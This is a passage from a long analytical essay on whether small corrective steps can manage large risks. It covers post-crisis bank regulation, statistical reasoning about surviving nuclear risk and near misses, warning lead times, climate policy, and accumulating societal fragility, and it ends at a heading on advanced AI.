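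Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2014), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, concluded more cautiously that simple methods can do better when data are scarce or extreme losses are fairly common. Some economists thought Haldane wanted to go too far. VoxEU's *Why supervisors should continue measuring financial risks* compares capital requirements to seawalls. Higher walls give more protection but cost more, so it makes sense to match their height to the risk.

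The test is also limited because most large banks outside North America had no leverage ratio to meet before the crisis, so they had no reason to manipulate it. If regulators had relied on that ratio alone, a bank could have sold its government bonds and bought risky loans without needing more capital. Using both the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio, as Basel III does, is a reasonable answer, because when a bank games one, the other will often still limit it.

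### Laws made in a crisis

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, while economists were still arguing about what had caused the financial crisis. Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks the United States makes most of its important financial laws this way. She argues that voters and newspapers demand action, so legislators adopt proposals already written for a different problem. Dodd-Frank is 848 pages long and required agencies to write 400 rules. By its first anniversary, the agencies had missed 104 deadlines. The act did nothing about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed mortgage companies that Romano considers central to the crisis.

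Bad provisions last because American laws are hard to repeal. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required outside auditors to check companies' internal controls. By Romano's account, exempting even the smallest firms took eight years and another act of Congress.

She therefore wants financial laws to expire after five or six years unless Congress renews them (a sunset clause). Each law would state in advance what reviewers should measure, such as the stability of banks or the cost of credit to small businesses. A panel of independent experts would recommend keeping, changing or dropping the law, and Congress would have to vote. Romano and Levin, in *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy*, add that financial firms keep inventing new products, so even a sensible rule can stop working.

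Romano objects to uniform worldwide rules for a related reason. If every country uses the same rules, an error affects all of them, and regulators have no other system to compare theirs with. She would rather let countries experiment. She also doubts that the uniform rules reflect the best available knowledge. Under Basel I, she writes, Japan, the United States and the Europeans each got a favourite asset accepted as capital. The American one was the right to collect payments on mortgages owned by others. Basel III kept all three assets, with the same 10 percent limit on each.

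Different rules in each country would have a drawback too, because a country can attract banks by being lax, and a large bank that fails under weak rules will hurt its creditors abroad. Basel I was partly an attempt to stop countries from competing for banks in this way.

The best-known reply to Romano came from John Coffee of Columbia Law School, in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). Coffee argued that banks always have a strong interest in financial rules, while millions of savers pay attention only after a crash, so a crisis is the one time savers can win. He thought the greater danger was that Congress would do too little, because regulators and lobbyists soon cut back rules that go too far. A review five years later would give banks another chance to weaken the rules, when savers were no longer paying attention.

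Romano answers that labour unions, pension funds and trial lawyers lobby on financial laws at all times, and that banks often disagree with one another. She also argues that banks would find public hearings on renewal harder to control than quiet negotiations with an agency. She cites the 35 American states that adopted sunset reviews in the late 1970s. The reviews ended some agencies and improved others, though she concedes that research on them is limited and mostly qualitative.

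Her case for regular review is strong, but the case for automatic expiry is weaker. An expired European pesticide approval takes the product off the market and leaves its maker to argue for its return, whereas an expired financial law removes a protection, and a divided Congress could let that happen by failing to act. Timing is also a problem, because a review of Dodd-Frank in 2015 or 2016 would have fallen in a calm period, and the reviewers would have had to guess whether few banks were failing because of the law or because nothing had tested it.

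### The failures of 2023

In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically face the strictest Dodd-Frank rules from $50 billion to $250 billion. Three years earlier, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank had asked for lighter treatment of banks like his. By the end of 2022 his bank had about $209 billion in assets and had put much of its customers' money into long-term government-backed bonds.

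Such bonds almost never default, so they had very low risk weights, but they lose value when interest rates rise. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent a year is worth about 20 percent less once investors can get 4 percent elsewhere. Accounting rules let the bank record most of its bonds at their purchase price. Its published accounts showed that its losses on those bonds came to about $15 billion, almost as much as its entire capital.

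About 94 percent of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Signature Bank failed that weekend and First Republic in May. The government protected all depositors at the first two banks, including the uninsured ones, and the Fed offered other banks loans against their bonds at face value. These measures stopped the panic quickly, but large depositors also learned from them that they may not need to worry about where they keep their money.

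More testing might not have helped. The Fed's 2022 stress test, a simulated crisis for large banks, assumed a severe recession with very low interest rates, although rates were already rising. Silicon Valley Bank was not due to take the test until 2024. Regulators had prepared for another recession like the last one, but the bank failed because of rising interest rates, a basic banking risk.

### The rule changes of 2025 and 2026

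The 2023 failures led to one direct correction. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would make banks with roughly $100 billion to $700 billion in assets include in their capital most unrealised gains and losses on bonds they might sell, but not on bonds they have declared they will keep until maturity. The change would be phased in over five years. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank had unrealised losses of about $2.5 billion on the bonds it might sell, so the new rule would have revealed only a small part of its problem.

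Most of the other changes reduce requirements. In November 2025 US regulators loosened the leverage ratio for the largest banks, effective April 2026. The Federal Reserve (2025) expected the change to reduce required capital by less than 2 percent at the banks' parent companies and by more at the banks themselves. The change weakens the measure that best predicted failure among large banks in 2008. The argument for the change is that a leverage ratio requires as much capital for a government bond as for a risky loan, so a tight one discourages banks from holding safe assets.

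Regulators have also reversed direction on the last part of Basel III. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) traces it from an international agreement in 2017 to an American proposal in July 2023 and a second one in March 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), the 2023 version would have raised capital requirements by about 16 percent for the companies it covered, and a 2024 revision by 9 percent for the largest. The 2026 version would lower them modestly. The 2026 proposals would also remove the limit on how much of a bank's mortgage servicing rights can count as capital, which would make the American part of Romano's bargain more generous.

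Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that the Fed should finalise the rules that month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). If it does, the United States will have taken nine years to adopt the last part of the response to a crisis that began in 2007.

Some of the proposed changes are improvements. The largest banks pay a surcharge that depends partly on their size and connections at the end of the year, which gives them a reason to shrink briefly in December. The Fed would use averages over the year instead. The banks disagree about a change to another part of the surcharge, which concerns short-term borrowing. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley support the change, while JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America have raised concerns. Romano was right that banks don't lobby as one, but here they were arguing over how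 to divide the benefits of looser rules.

The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) argues that a decade of experience has shown where the rules can be eased safely, and that banks will still have substantially more capital than before 2008. That may be right, and excessive requirements do make loans more expensive. But most of that decade was calm, and the government intervened on a large scale when trouble came in 2020 and 2023, so it is hard to say how the banks would have managed without help.

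The stress tests have the same weakness. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the largest banks lost less capital in the June 2026 test than in any since the Fed reformed the system in 2020. A good result can mean that the banks are stronger or that the imagined crisis was easier for them. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed voted 6–1 in September to average the results over two years and invite public comment on the scenarios each year. Outsiders may spot a gap like the missing rise in interest rates in 2022, but banks can also argue against the scenarios that would hurt them most and prepare for the ones the Fed chooses.

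## What a record of survival proves

When regulators eased bank rules after a mostly calm decade, they relied partly on the idea that a system that has coped so far will keep coping. People often reason the same way about humanity. Even von Neumann, after all his warnings in 1955, wrote that the species "seems to have a congenital ability to come through", in a passage Watney quotes. Nuclear war is the obvious test of this confidence. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, and there has been no nuclear exchange in the 81 years since.

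### What 81 quiet years rule out

Suppose that the chance of a nuclear exchange, *p*, is the same every year, and that what happens in one year doesn't affect the next. The chance of 81 quiet years in a row is then (1 − *p*)⁸¹. Statisticians commonly reject a value of *p* if it would produce such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value that passes this test is

*p* = 1 − 0.05¹ᐟ⁸¹ ≈ 3.6 percent.

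At that rate, the chance of an exchange within the next century would be about 97 percent. But 81 years without one is also what people would expect if the risk were close to zero.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of an exchange within a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |
| 10% | 0.02% | Over 99.9% |

The record of survival is very strong evidence against a yearly risk of 10 percent, but it is only about twice as likely if the risk is 0.1 percent as if it is 1 percent. Someone who thought 0.1 percent and 1 percent equally plausible in 1945 should still give the 1 percent figure a chance of about a third.

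Published estimates differ by more than that. *What Are the Odds* (Lundgren, 2013) put the chance of nuclear war over the previous 66 years above 50 percent, or at least 1 percent a year. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked experts and people with a record of accurate geopolitical forecasts for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median answer was 5 percent and the forecasters gave 1 percent, according to the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*. Those answers imply yearly risks of roughly 0.24 and 0.05 percent. Both groups were judging a narrower event than Lundgren was, but the historical record couldn't settle the disagreement even if they had all estimated the same event.

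The risk was plainly not constant in the past. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the cryptographer Martin Hellman thinks that the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk between 1955 and 2021. He still uses a constant rate for the future because nobody knows when the next such month will come. But if most of the danger lies in crises of that kind, people have survived only one trial rather than 81. At the same 95 percent level, one success rules out only risks above 95 percent per crisis.

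The risk may also have fallen as governments learned to live with nuclear weapons, but the long peace between the great powers is still too short to show whether it has. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) simulated the wars of 1823 to 2003 as if the underlying risk had never changed. Most of the simulated histories contained a peace at least as long as the one after the Second World War. A constant risk could therefore have produced the long peace, though the simulations don't show that the risk was constant. Under the same assumption, the model gives a 43 percent chance of another war as deadly as that one within a hundred years.

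### Histories with nobody left to record them

The calculation also assumes that someone would have survived a catastrophe to count it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that people therefore underestimate the most destructive hazards. They were thinking mainly of natural hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets like the Earth. In a given period, each has a 50 percent chance of a huge volcanic eruption, and an eruption leaves survivors on only one planet in ten. About 500 planets have no eruption, and about 50 have one but still have survivors. If the people on these 550 planets combined their records, they would find an eruption on only one planet in eleven, or 9 percent. The true risk is 5.5 times as high. If every eruption killed everyone on the planet, the survivors elsewhere would find no eruptions in their records,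 however high the true risk was.

Even if this argument is right, it matters much less for nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors to record it. If historians survived in nine of every ten histories with a nuclear war, the same calculation would give an underestimate of about 6 percent.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the argument altogether, though he accepts that survivorship can mislead. Suppose a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. Their long lives provide almost no evidence about the diet, because she would have found some centenarians whether or not it was healthy. But if she had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, she would have good evidence that it was healthy.

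To decide which case resembles humanity's, Thomas imagines Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, where there is no danger of extinction. Both know Earth's full history. Jill would be alive even if life on Earth had ended, so she can treat its survival as evidence that eruptions there are rare. Jack has the same information, and Thomas sees no reason for him to reach a different conclusion just because he lives on Earth.

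He thinks it is a mistake to correct the frequency of past eruptions without also counting survival as evidence. Suppose people have survived eleven periods and found traces of one eruption. As before, each eruption has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone.

| | If the risk is 1 in 11 per period | If the risk is 1 in 2 per period |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of surviving all eleven periods** | 39% | 0.14% |
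| **Chance that survivors find exactly one eruption** | 10% | 39% |
| **Chance of both** | 3.9% | 0.05% |

All the evidence together favours the lower risk by about seventy to one, because the higher risk would almost certainly have killed the survivors by now. Survivors who look only at the middle row will think the higher risk is about four times as likely as the lower one.

A forum essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, had already made a similar objection. Others still defend the idea. Turchin (2022) argues in *A Pin and a Balloon* that humanity may live in a world where a natural catastrophe is long overdue and a small human action could set it off. Thomas admits that his case depends on a disputed principle about when people should match their beliefs to known chances. His argument about Jack and Jill is still persuasive, and it implies that survival counts as ordinary evidence, which is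 strong when the record is long. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. Surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the yearly risk of natural extinction is 1 in 100 million than if it is 1 in 14,000. The record for nuclear weapons is only 81 years long, so the limit is still 3.6 percent.

### How close the near misses came

People can learn more from the years without a catastrophe by looking at how close each year came to one. Hellman compares each year to a coin toss in which tails means no catastrophe. A coin that wobbles on its edge before landing on tails is more worrying than one that falls flat.

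The supersonic airliner Concorde had no fatal accidents until July 2000, so by that measure it looked perfectly safe. But its tyres failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures punctured a fuel tank. In the crash of 2000, a tyre burst and a tank ruptured, as engineers had seen many times before, and the fuel caught fire.

The nuclear equivalents are harder to interpret. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. Their crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept team, recalled in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002) that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouted "We're going to blast them now!" but then controlled his temper, consulted two other officers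 and decided to surface. One of the two was Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade. The British magazine Peace News compared Orlov's account with those of two other officers on board and found that in all three, Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared while the submarine was still underwater. It adds that he needed the consent of both officers he consulted to fire.

Another version places the danger after B-59 had surfaced. The National Security Archive (2022), which collects declassified documents, interviewed Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine in the brigade. By his account, American planes and searchlights convinced Savitsky that war had begun, and he called for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo. While a signals officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway, Arkhipov saw that the Americans were only signalling and called the captain back, so the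 order never reached the torpedo crew. In a public talk in 1997, Arkhipov described a dazzled and confused captain but did not mention a nuclear order.

Hellman suggests a chance of around 25 percent that B-59 would have used its torpedo, since one of two officers wanted to. That estimate is close to guesswork, and it should probably be lower if Savitsky's order never left the conning tower. Participants' estimates of the danger in the whole crisis also varied widely. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in a hundred. Neither man knew about the nuclear torpedoes, or about the battlefield nuclear weapons that Soviet troops had in Cuba to resist an invasion.

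The second famous case is a false alarm on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a Soviet warning centre when satellites reported five American missiles, as Sweeney (2022) recounts in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*. Petrov had learned in training to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack, and radar had not confirmed these five. He told his superiors that the alarm was false.

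Petrov, who is popularly credited with preventing a nuclear war, showed courage and good judgement, but he was probably not the last safeguard. The computer also sent satellite warnings automatically to higher command centres, and at least three more levels of command would have assessed the one he received. The Soviet Union had organised its forces to absorb an attack and then retaliate, so on a satellite warning alone its leaders would probably have done no more than issue a preliminary order to prepare for retaliation. Nobody can be sure how they would have behaved that autumn, a few weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner.

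*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war. An article from CRASSH, a Cambridge research centre, presents such histories as somewhat reassuring, because cool heads have tended to prevail and each step towards war was unlikely. If the 60 incidents were equally dangerous, the absence of war would rule out an average risk above about 5 percent per incident. But an average risk of 1 percent would still have given a 45 percent chance of war by now.

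### What governments learned from them

An incrementalist can reply that near misses provide feedback, because they reveal weaknesses without killing anyone and governments can then repair them. Watney counts the hotline, the test bans and the Non-Proliferation Treaty among the small corrections that got the world through the nuclear age, but only some of these came from near misses. He adds, however, that on at least two occasions everything depended on a single Soviet officer.

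| Change | What led to it |
|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963 | The Cuban crisis, when Washington took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages |
| Ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, 1963 | The same crisis, along with public alarm about fallout and several years of earlier talks |
| End of routine American alert flights with nuclear bombs, 1968 | Crashes of armed bombers in Spain and Greenland |
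| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Mainly the fear that many more countries would build nuclear weapons |
| US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, 1972 | Collisions and dangerous manoeuvres by the two navies during the 1960s |
| Separate test site and better error checks for American warning computers, from 1979 | False alarms caused by a training tape and, seven months later, a faulty chip |

Four of the six closely followed accidents or near misses, which is a respectable record for trial and error. The repairs were also sensible. For example, the agreement on incidents at sea barred ships from shining searchlights at each other's bridges. The agreement might have helped B-59, but it came ten years later, in response to other encounters. The Soviet submarine commanders had left the B-59 incident out of the report they drafted for Moscow, and no newspaper published the story until 1995.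 Soviet engineers could correct the satellite system after Petrov's false alarm, but Western governments couldn't learn from it because they didn't know about it until after the Cold War.

The corrections also left the larger arrangement in place. *Appendix and Supplement to Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models American and Russian warning systems and launch procedures as essentially unchanged since about 1975. Chatham House argues that the hotline gives a false sense of security, since leaders still distrust one another and rely on fallible data under time pressure. A hotline would not have helped aboard B-59, because neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev knew what was happening there. In 1999, 37 years after Arkhipov calmed his captain, NATO still relied on one officer's refusal when a British general in Kosovo rejected an American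 superior's order that he feared would start a fight with Russian troops. Forecasters in the study presented at the Belfer Center rated a better crisis communication system between several countries as the most promising way to reduce the risk.

Governments have therefore shown competence at correcting errors that people survived and could investigate. They have corrected spraying schedules, bank rules and faulty warning computers, often late but usually before the damage became unbearable. They have never had to recover from a nuclear exchange, so these successes are poor evidence that they could. A good outcome also doesn't prove good management, as Crutzen's point about chlorine and bromine showed.

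New hazards have hardly any record. If a technology has existed for five years without a catastrophe, that record cannot rule out a yearly risk of 45 percent.

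## Whether warnings come early enough to act on

People facing a new hazard have too short a record to learn much from, so they depend on early warnings. Defenders of small steps tend to assume that warnings will come in time, while critics tend to assume they won't. If a hazard grows steadily, a short calculation shows how much time a warning leaves to act.

### How much time a warning leaves

Suppose that a hazard doubles every *d* years, and that people get the first clear warning when it has reached a share *w* of the level at which the harm becomes irreversible. The time left is

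*d* × log₂(1/*w*).

The logarithm gives the number of doublings that remain. In the time those doublings take, people have to recognise the danger, decide what to do, carry out the decision and wait for it to take effect. If all this takes longer than the time left, the correction will come too late.

If the warning comes when a hazard is at one quarter of its irreversible level, two doublings remain. A hazard that grows by 7 percent a year doubles in about ten years, which leaves about 20 years to act. A hazard that doubles every four months, a rate close to some recent measurements of AI abilities, leaves eight months.

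| Warning comes at | Growth of 7% a year | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| **1/2 of the irreversible level** | 10 years | 4 months |
| **1/4** | 20 years | 8 months |
| **1/16** | 41 years | 1 year 4 months |
| **1/1,024** | 102 years | 3 years 4 months |

Governments took 13 years to get from the first warning about CFCs to a treaty. At that speed, they would have about seven years left to deal with the slower hazard, but they would be more than twelve years late for the faster one, which allows only eight months. Even an adjustment to the Montreal Protocol, which binds members about six months after they agree on it, would take up most of that time.

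Better monitoring helps little against fast growth. To get 13 years' notice of a hazard that doubles every four months, people would have to detect it 39 doublings early, at about one part in 550 billion of the irreversible level. Slowing the growth helps more, because a hazard that takes twice as long to double leaves twice as much time, whatever the value of *w*. This favours modest early restrictions like the American aerosol ban, which gained time without solving the problem.

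People can also save time by making some decisions beforehand. A reactor's safety system shuts it down automatically when certain readings pass a limit, because an operator might take too long to decide.

### Where the formula misleads

The formula requires people to know the irreversible level, and they often don't. McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta (2025), in *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A*, put the tipping point for warm-water coral reefs between 1 and 1.5°C of global warming, with 1.2°C as the central estimate. The world has already warmed by about 1.35°C. At the current pace of roughly 0.1°C every five years, warming takes about 25 years to cross that range, so the world could have passed the threshold long ago or still have a few years left. It seems to be too late for many reefs. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre (2025), an assessment by 160 scientists found widespread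 dieback under way, though small refuges may survive.

The threshold can also depend on how fast people approach it. Researchers at Utrecht University used a climate model to study the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north and keep western Europe mild. When carbon dioxide rose by 0.5 parts per million a year, the currents survived 5°C of warming. When it rose by 2.5 parts per million a year, close to today's rate, they collapsed at around 2°C, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor That Could Trigger an Atlantic Ocean* (2026). The researchers ran the model only once at each rate, so the exact temperatures are uncertain. But if they are right about the mechanism, a faster rise in carbon dioxide both shortens the time left and lowers the warming at which the harm becomes irreversible.

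Some hazards worsen suddenly. In the simulations of a world without the Montreal Protocol, tropical ozone held steady for decades and then almost disappeared within five years. Someone applying the formula to those decades of readings would have found no growth in the hazard and concluded that there was plenty of time.

The formula can also make people too pessimistic, because what is growing may not be what does the harm. Americans drove more than twice as far in 2011 as in 1972, but about 40 percent fewer of them died on the roads. With climate change, the formula can make people too optimistic, because emissions have almost stopped growing but the warming continues as carbon dioxide accumulates in the air.

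### Climate change as a slow hazard

Scientists warned about climate change early. In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5°C. About 60 percent of the human-caused rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide since pre-industrial times came after 1979.

Governments agreed on a framework treaty in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, they pledged to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. That was 36 years after Charney's report, nearly three times as long as they took to act on CFCs, and most countries still had to carry out their pledges.

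The response has had some effect. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) put greenhouse gas emissions at 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as the year before. Emissions grew by 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 but have grown by only 0.8 percent a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4 percent this year, partly because of solar and wind power and partly because the Iran conflict disrupted oil supplies. Total carbon dioxide emissions will still rise, from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes, because people are also burning and clearing more forest and peat.

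Under current policies the world would warm by about 2.8°C by 2100, or 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). When governments signed the Paris Agreement, the world was heading for around 4°C according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, or 3 to 3.5°C according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. The warming expected under current policies has therefore fallen by between 0.2 and 1.2°C. Even half a degree less warming would help. Dawn cites estimates that 1.5°C of warming would destroy at least 70 percent of coral reefs, and 2°C would destroy 99 percent.

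But the delay means that warming will now exceed the 1.5°C goal by more than 0.1°C whatever governments do, according to UNEP. In the best case UNEP still considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. Countries have not pledged nearly enough to achieve that.

| | Cut needed, compared with 2025 | Cut if countries keep their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| **By 2030** | 18% | 5–8% |
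| **By 2035** | 45% | 11–15% |

Countries could have kept warming almost entirely within 1.5°C by cutting emissions 5 percent a year starting in 2019. They would now have to cut them 5.7 percent a year to achieve a worse result, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints UNEP's summary.

That result also requires people to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century. New forests already remove a good deal, but deforestation releases more than they absorb. Each year, the newer removal technologies offset less than 30 minutes' worth of the world's fossil emissions. Even if the temperature comes back down, the world will not return to its earlier state. Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* reports a projection that the 5 to 10 centimetres of sea-level rise expected by 2050 will double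 flooding across the Indian Ocean and tropical Pacific and turn fresh water salty.

In the formula's terms, people recognised the danger in reasonable time, then used up most of the margin deciding what to do and doing it. Shah (2026), in *Five Facts You Need To Know From The U.N.'s Major Emissions Gap*, quotes Anne Olhoff, who co-wrote the UNEP report, telling reporters that the world had "spent decades postponing cuts". An incrementalist can point out that the progress came mostly from small steps. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* credits an "ugly mishmash" of efficiency standards, subsidies, research grants and rebates, which came after governments had struggled to enact neater policies such as a price on carbon. Small steps did lower the expected warming, but relying on them was tolerable only because the climate changes slowly enough that there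 was still something worth saving after forty years of delay.

### Small policies that are hard to reverse

If the time left is limited, small steps have to add up before it runs out. Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012), in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, propose a way to make them do so. They call climate change a "super wicked" problem, one with four features:

- Time is running out.
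- The people trying to solve the problem also cause it.
- No central authority can deal with it.
- Governments put off action even when they know that waiting will cost more.

The last feature is like the problem of a smoker who means to quit next week. She can pay a friend on Monday to hide her cigarettes on Thursday, because she knows she will want one by then. Levin and colleagues want governments to bind their future selves in a similar way. They ask how to make a policy hard to reverse from the start, how to build support over time among the people it covers, and how to bring in more people. They consider the first useful but the other two essential.

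Their main historical example is American health insurance. In the 1930s the government exempted prepaid hospital plans from tax, which looked like a minor decision. Members liked the benefit, and employers and hospitals learned to run the system. The Blue Cross plans grew from 600,000 members in 1937 to more than 15 million in 1945. By then a large part of the country had a reason to defend private insurance.

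Levin and colleagues call this kind of growth progressive incrementalism. They contrast it with ordinary incrementalism, in which small changes go back and forth, and with "big bang" policies that demand immediate change from everyone. They expect big bangs to fail to pass or to provoke a backlash. According to IPPA, an association of public policy scholars, Cashore has since described the policies he seeks as levers that are "easy to pull" but "hard to reverse".

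Two of the policies Levin and colleagues used as examples have since been tested. British Columbia introduced a carbon tax in 2008 and used the money to cut other taxes. It abolished the tax for consumers in April 2025, although large industrial emitters still pay a carbon price. Levin and colleagues had noted the weakness of carbon taxes, which impose obvious costs on particular people while spreading the benefits thinly. California's market in emission permits did better, and in 2025 the state extended it to 2045.

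Solar power is better evidence for their idea. From 2000, Germany guaranteed high prices to people who fed solar electricity into the grid. Manufacturers expanded, their costs fell, and countries with no interest in German climate policy began buying panels because they were cheap. Second Thoughts estimates that panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as they did when the essay appeared. A later government could repeal the subsidy but could not make the panels expensive again. In 2025, the US Congress ended many of its clean energy tax credits early, but lower emissions elsewhere will probably outweigh the American reversals (Tandon and Keating 2025, in *UNEP*).

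The proposal has a serious drawback, because a policy that is hard to repeal is also hard to correct. Since 2005 the United States has required fuel companies to blend biofuel into petrol, mostly ethanol made from maize. Tyler Lark and colleagues (2022) estimated that this ethanol causes at least as much warming as petrol, and probably more, when emissions from ploughing up land to grow the maize are included. Other researchers dispute this, but even if Lark is right, the rule would be hard to change because maize farmers and ethanol producers now depend on it and defend it. Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. In the American health insurance example, the tax exemption similarly made it harder for the country to cover everyone.

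Governments can reduce this danger by entrenching a procedure and leaving its details open to revision. The Montreal Protocol, for example, is hard to leave, but its members can change its limits every few years.

### When no single step is fatal

A hazard can outrun the people correcting it, but small decisions that each look reasonable can also do great harm. The economist Alfred Kahn (1966) called this the "tyranny of small decisions" and illustrated it with the railway to Ithaca, New York. Trains were the one reliable way to reach the town in bad weather. In good weather people preferred to drive, fly or take the bus, so the railway lost money and stopped carrying passengers. Each traveller had chosen only how to make one journey. Nobody had asked them whether they wanted to lose the railway, and Kahn thought they might have paid to keep it.

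The ecologist William Odum (1982) found the same pattern in the coastal marshes of Connecticut and Massachusetts. People destroyed almost half of them between 1950 and 1970, though nobody had decided to destroy that much marshland.

Suppose a town has a marsh of 100 plots that soaks up floodwater. Building on a plot earns its owner $1 million. If owners build on *n* plots, the town suffers extra flood damage of $20,000 × *n*². If every owner builds, they earn $100 million and the town loses $200 million.

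A planning board could prevent this while still deciding one permit at a time. The 25th plot adds $980,000 of damage and the 26th adds $1.02 million, so a board that counts all the damage will stop at 25. But if floods vary so much from year to year that nobody would notice an extra $4 million, the board will find no harm in any single permit and approve all 100.

Small steps are therefore dangerous when the harm falls on somebody else, or when the harm from each step is too small to detect. Lindblom's method is vulnerable to both problems. Officials leave some consequences for others to notice, and they compare each option with the present situation, which in the marsh gets a little worse every year.

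### Disasters with many small causes

Some philosophers and lawyers think this could happen to humanity as a whole. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh objects that Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event leaves out another route. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the "decisive" risk of a sudden AI takeover with an "accumulative" risk, in which AI causes many smaller harms, such as misinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and lost jobs. These harms interact and gradually weaken political and economic institutions, until an event that a healthier society would have survived causes a permanent collapse.

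This could happen without an obvious warning. Suppose a society has five independent protections against a severe shock and collapses only if all of them fail. If each has a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance of collapse is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If each deteriorates until it has a 40 percent chance of failing, the chance of collapse is 0.4⁵, or about 1 in 100. The risk of collapse has grown about a thousandfold, although each protection still works more often than not. An inspector who examined only one of them would report a problem, but not one that seemed to threaten the whole society.

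Kasirzadeh's argument is a good reason to treat the everyday harms of AI and the risk of extinction as related, but it is weaker as a forecast. Societies also repair their institutions, so the erosion has to outpace the repairs for a long time and in several places at once. Countries have often recovered from collapses, usually with outside help or trade. Nobody knows where the critical threshold lies, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against the hypothesis.

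In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), the legal scholars Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas make a broader case that does not depend on AI. They argue that researchers concentrate on hazards, such as asteroids or engineered viruses, and neglect vulnerability (the weaknesses that let a hazard do damage) and exposure (how much of society it can reach). The Irish famine of the 1840s shows how such factors affect the severity of a disaster. A plant disease destroyed potato crops in several European countries, but about a million people died in Ireland, where much of the population ate little else.

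Liu, Lauta and Maas worry that a government could prevent several dramatic hazards and still leave its society so fragile that a more ordinary one destroys it. Their advice resembles Wildavsky's resilience, and it works well in small steps. A country can add spare capacity to its power grid or plant a wider range of crops without predicting the next disaster, and it can stop if the measure proves wasteful. In the example above, reducing each protection's chance of failure from 40 to 30 percent would cut the chance of collapse by more than three quarters. Such measures help much less against a hazard that would overwhelm every protection at once.

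Incremental policy can therefore cause accumulative risks or reduce them, depending largely on whether somebody tracks the total. The planning board did well because it counted all the damage from each permit. The EPA similarly adds up people's exposure to all pesticides that harm the body in the same way. For most of the period from 1978 to 2025, American regulations also required federal agencies to consider a project's effects together with those of other past, present and likely future projects. The Trump administration withdrew those regulations in 2025.

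Knowing the total is not enough, though. Each year the Global Carbon Project publishes an estimate of how much more carbon dioxide people can emit before warming reaches 1.5°C. The estimate is now 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of emissions at the current rate, and no authority has the power to stop emissions once that amount is used up.

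## Advanced AI: whether early failures teach enough

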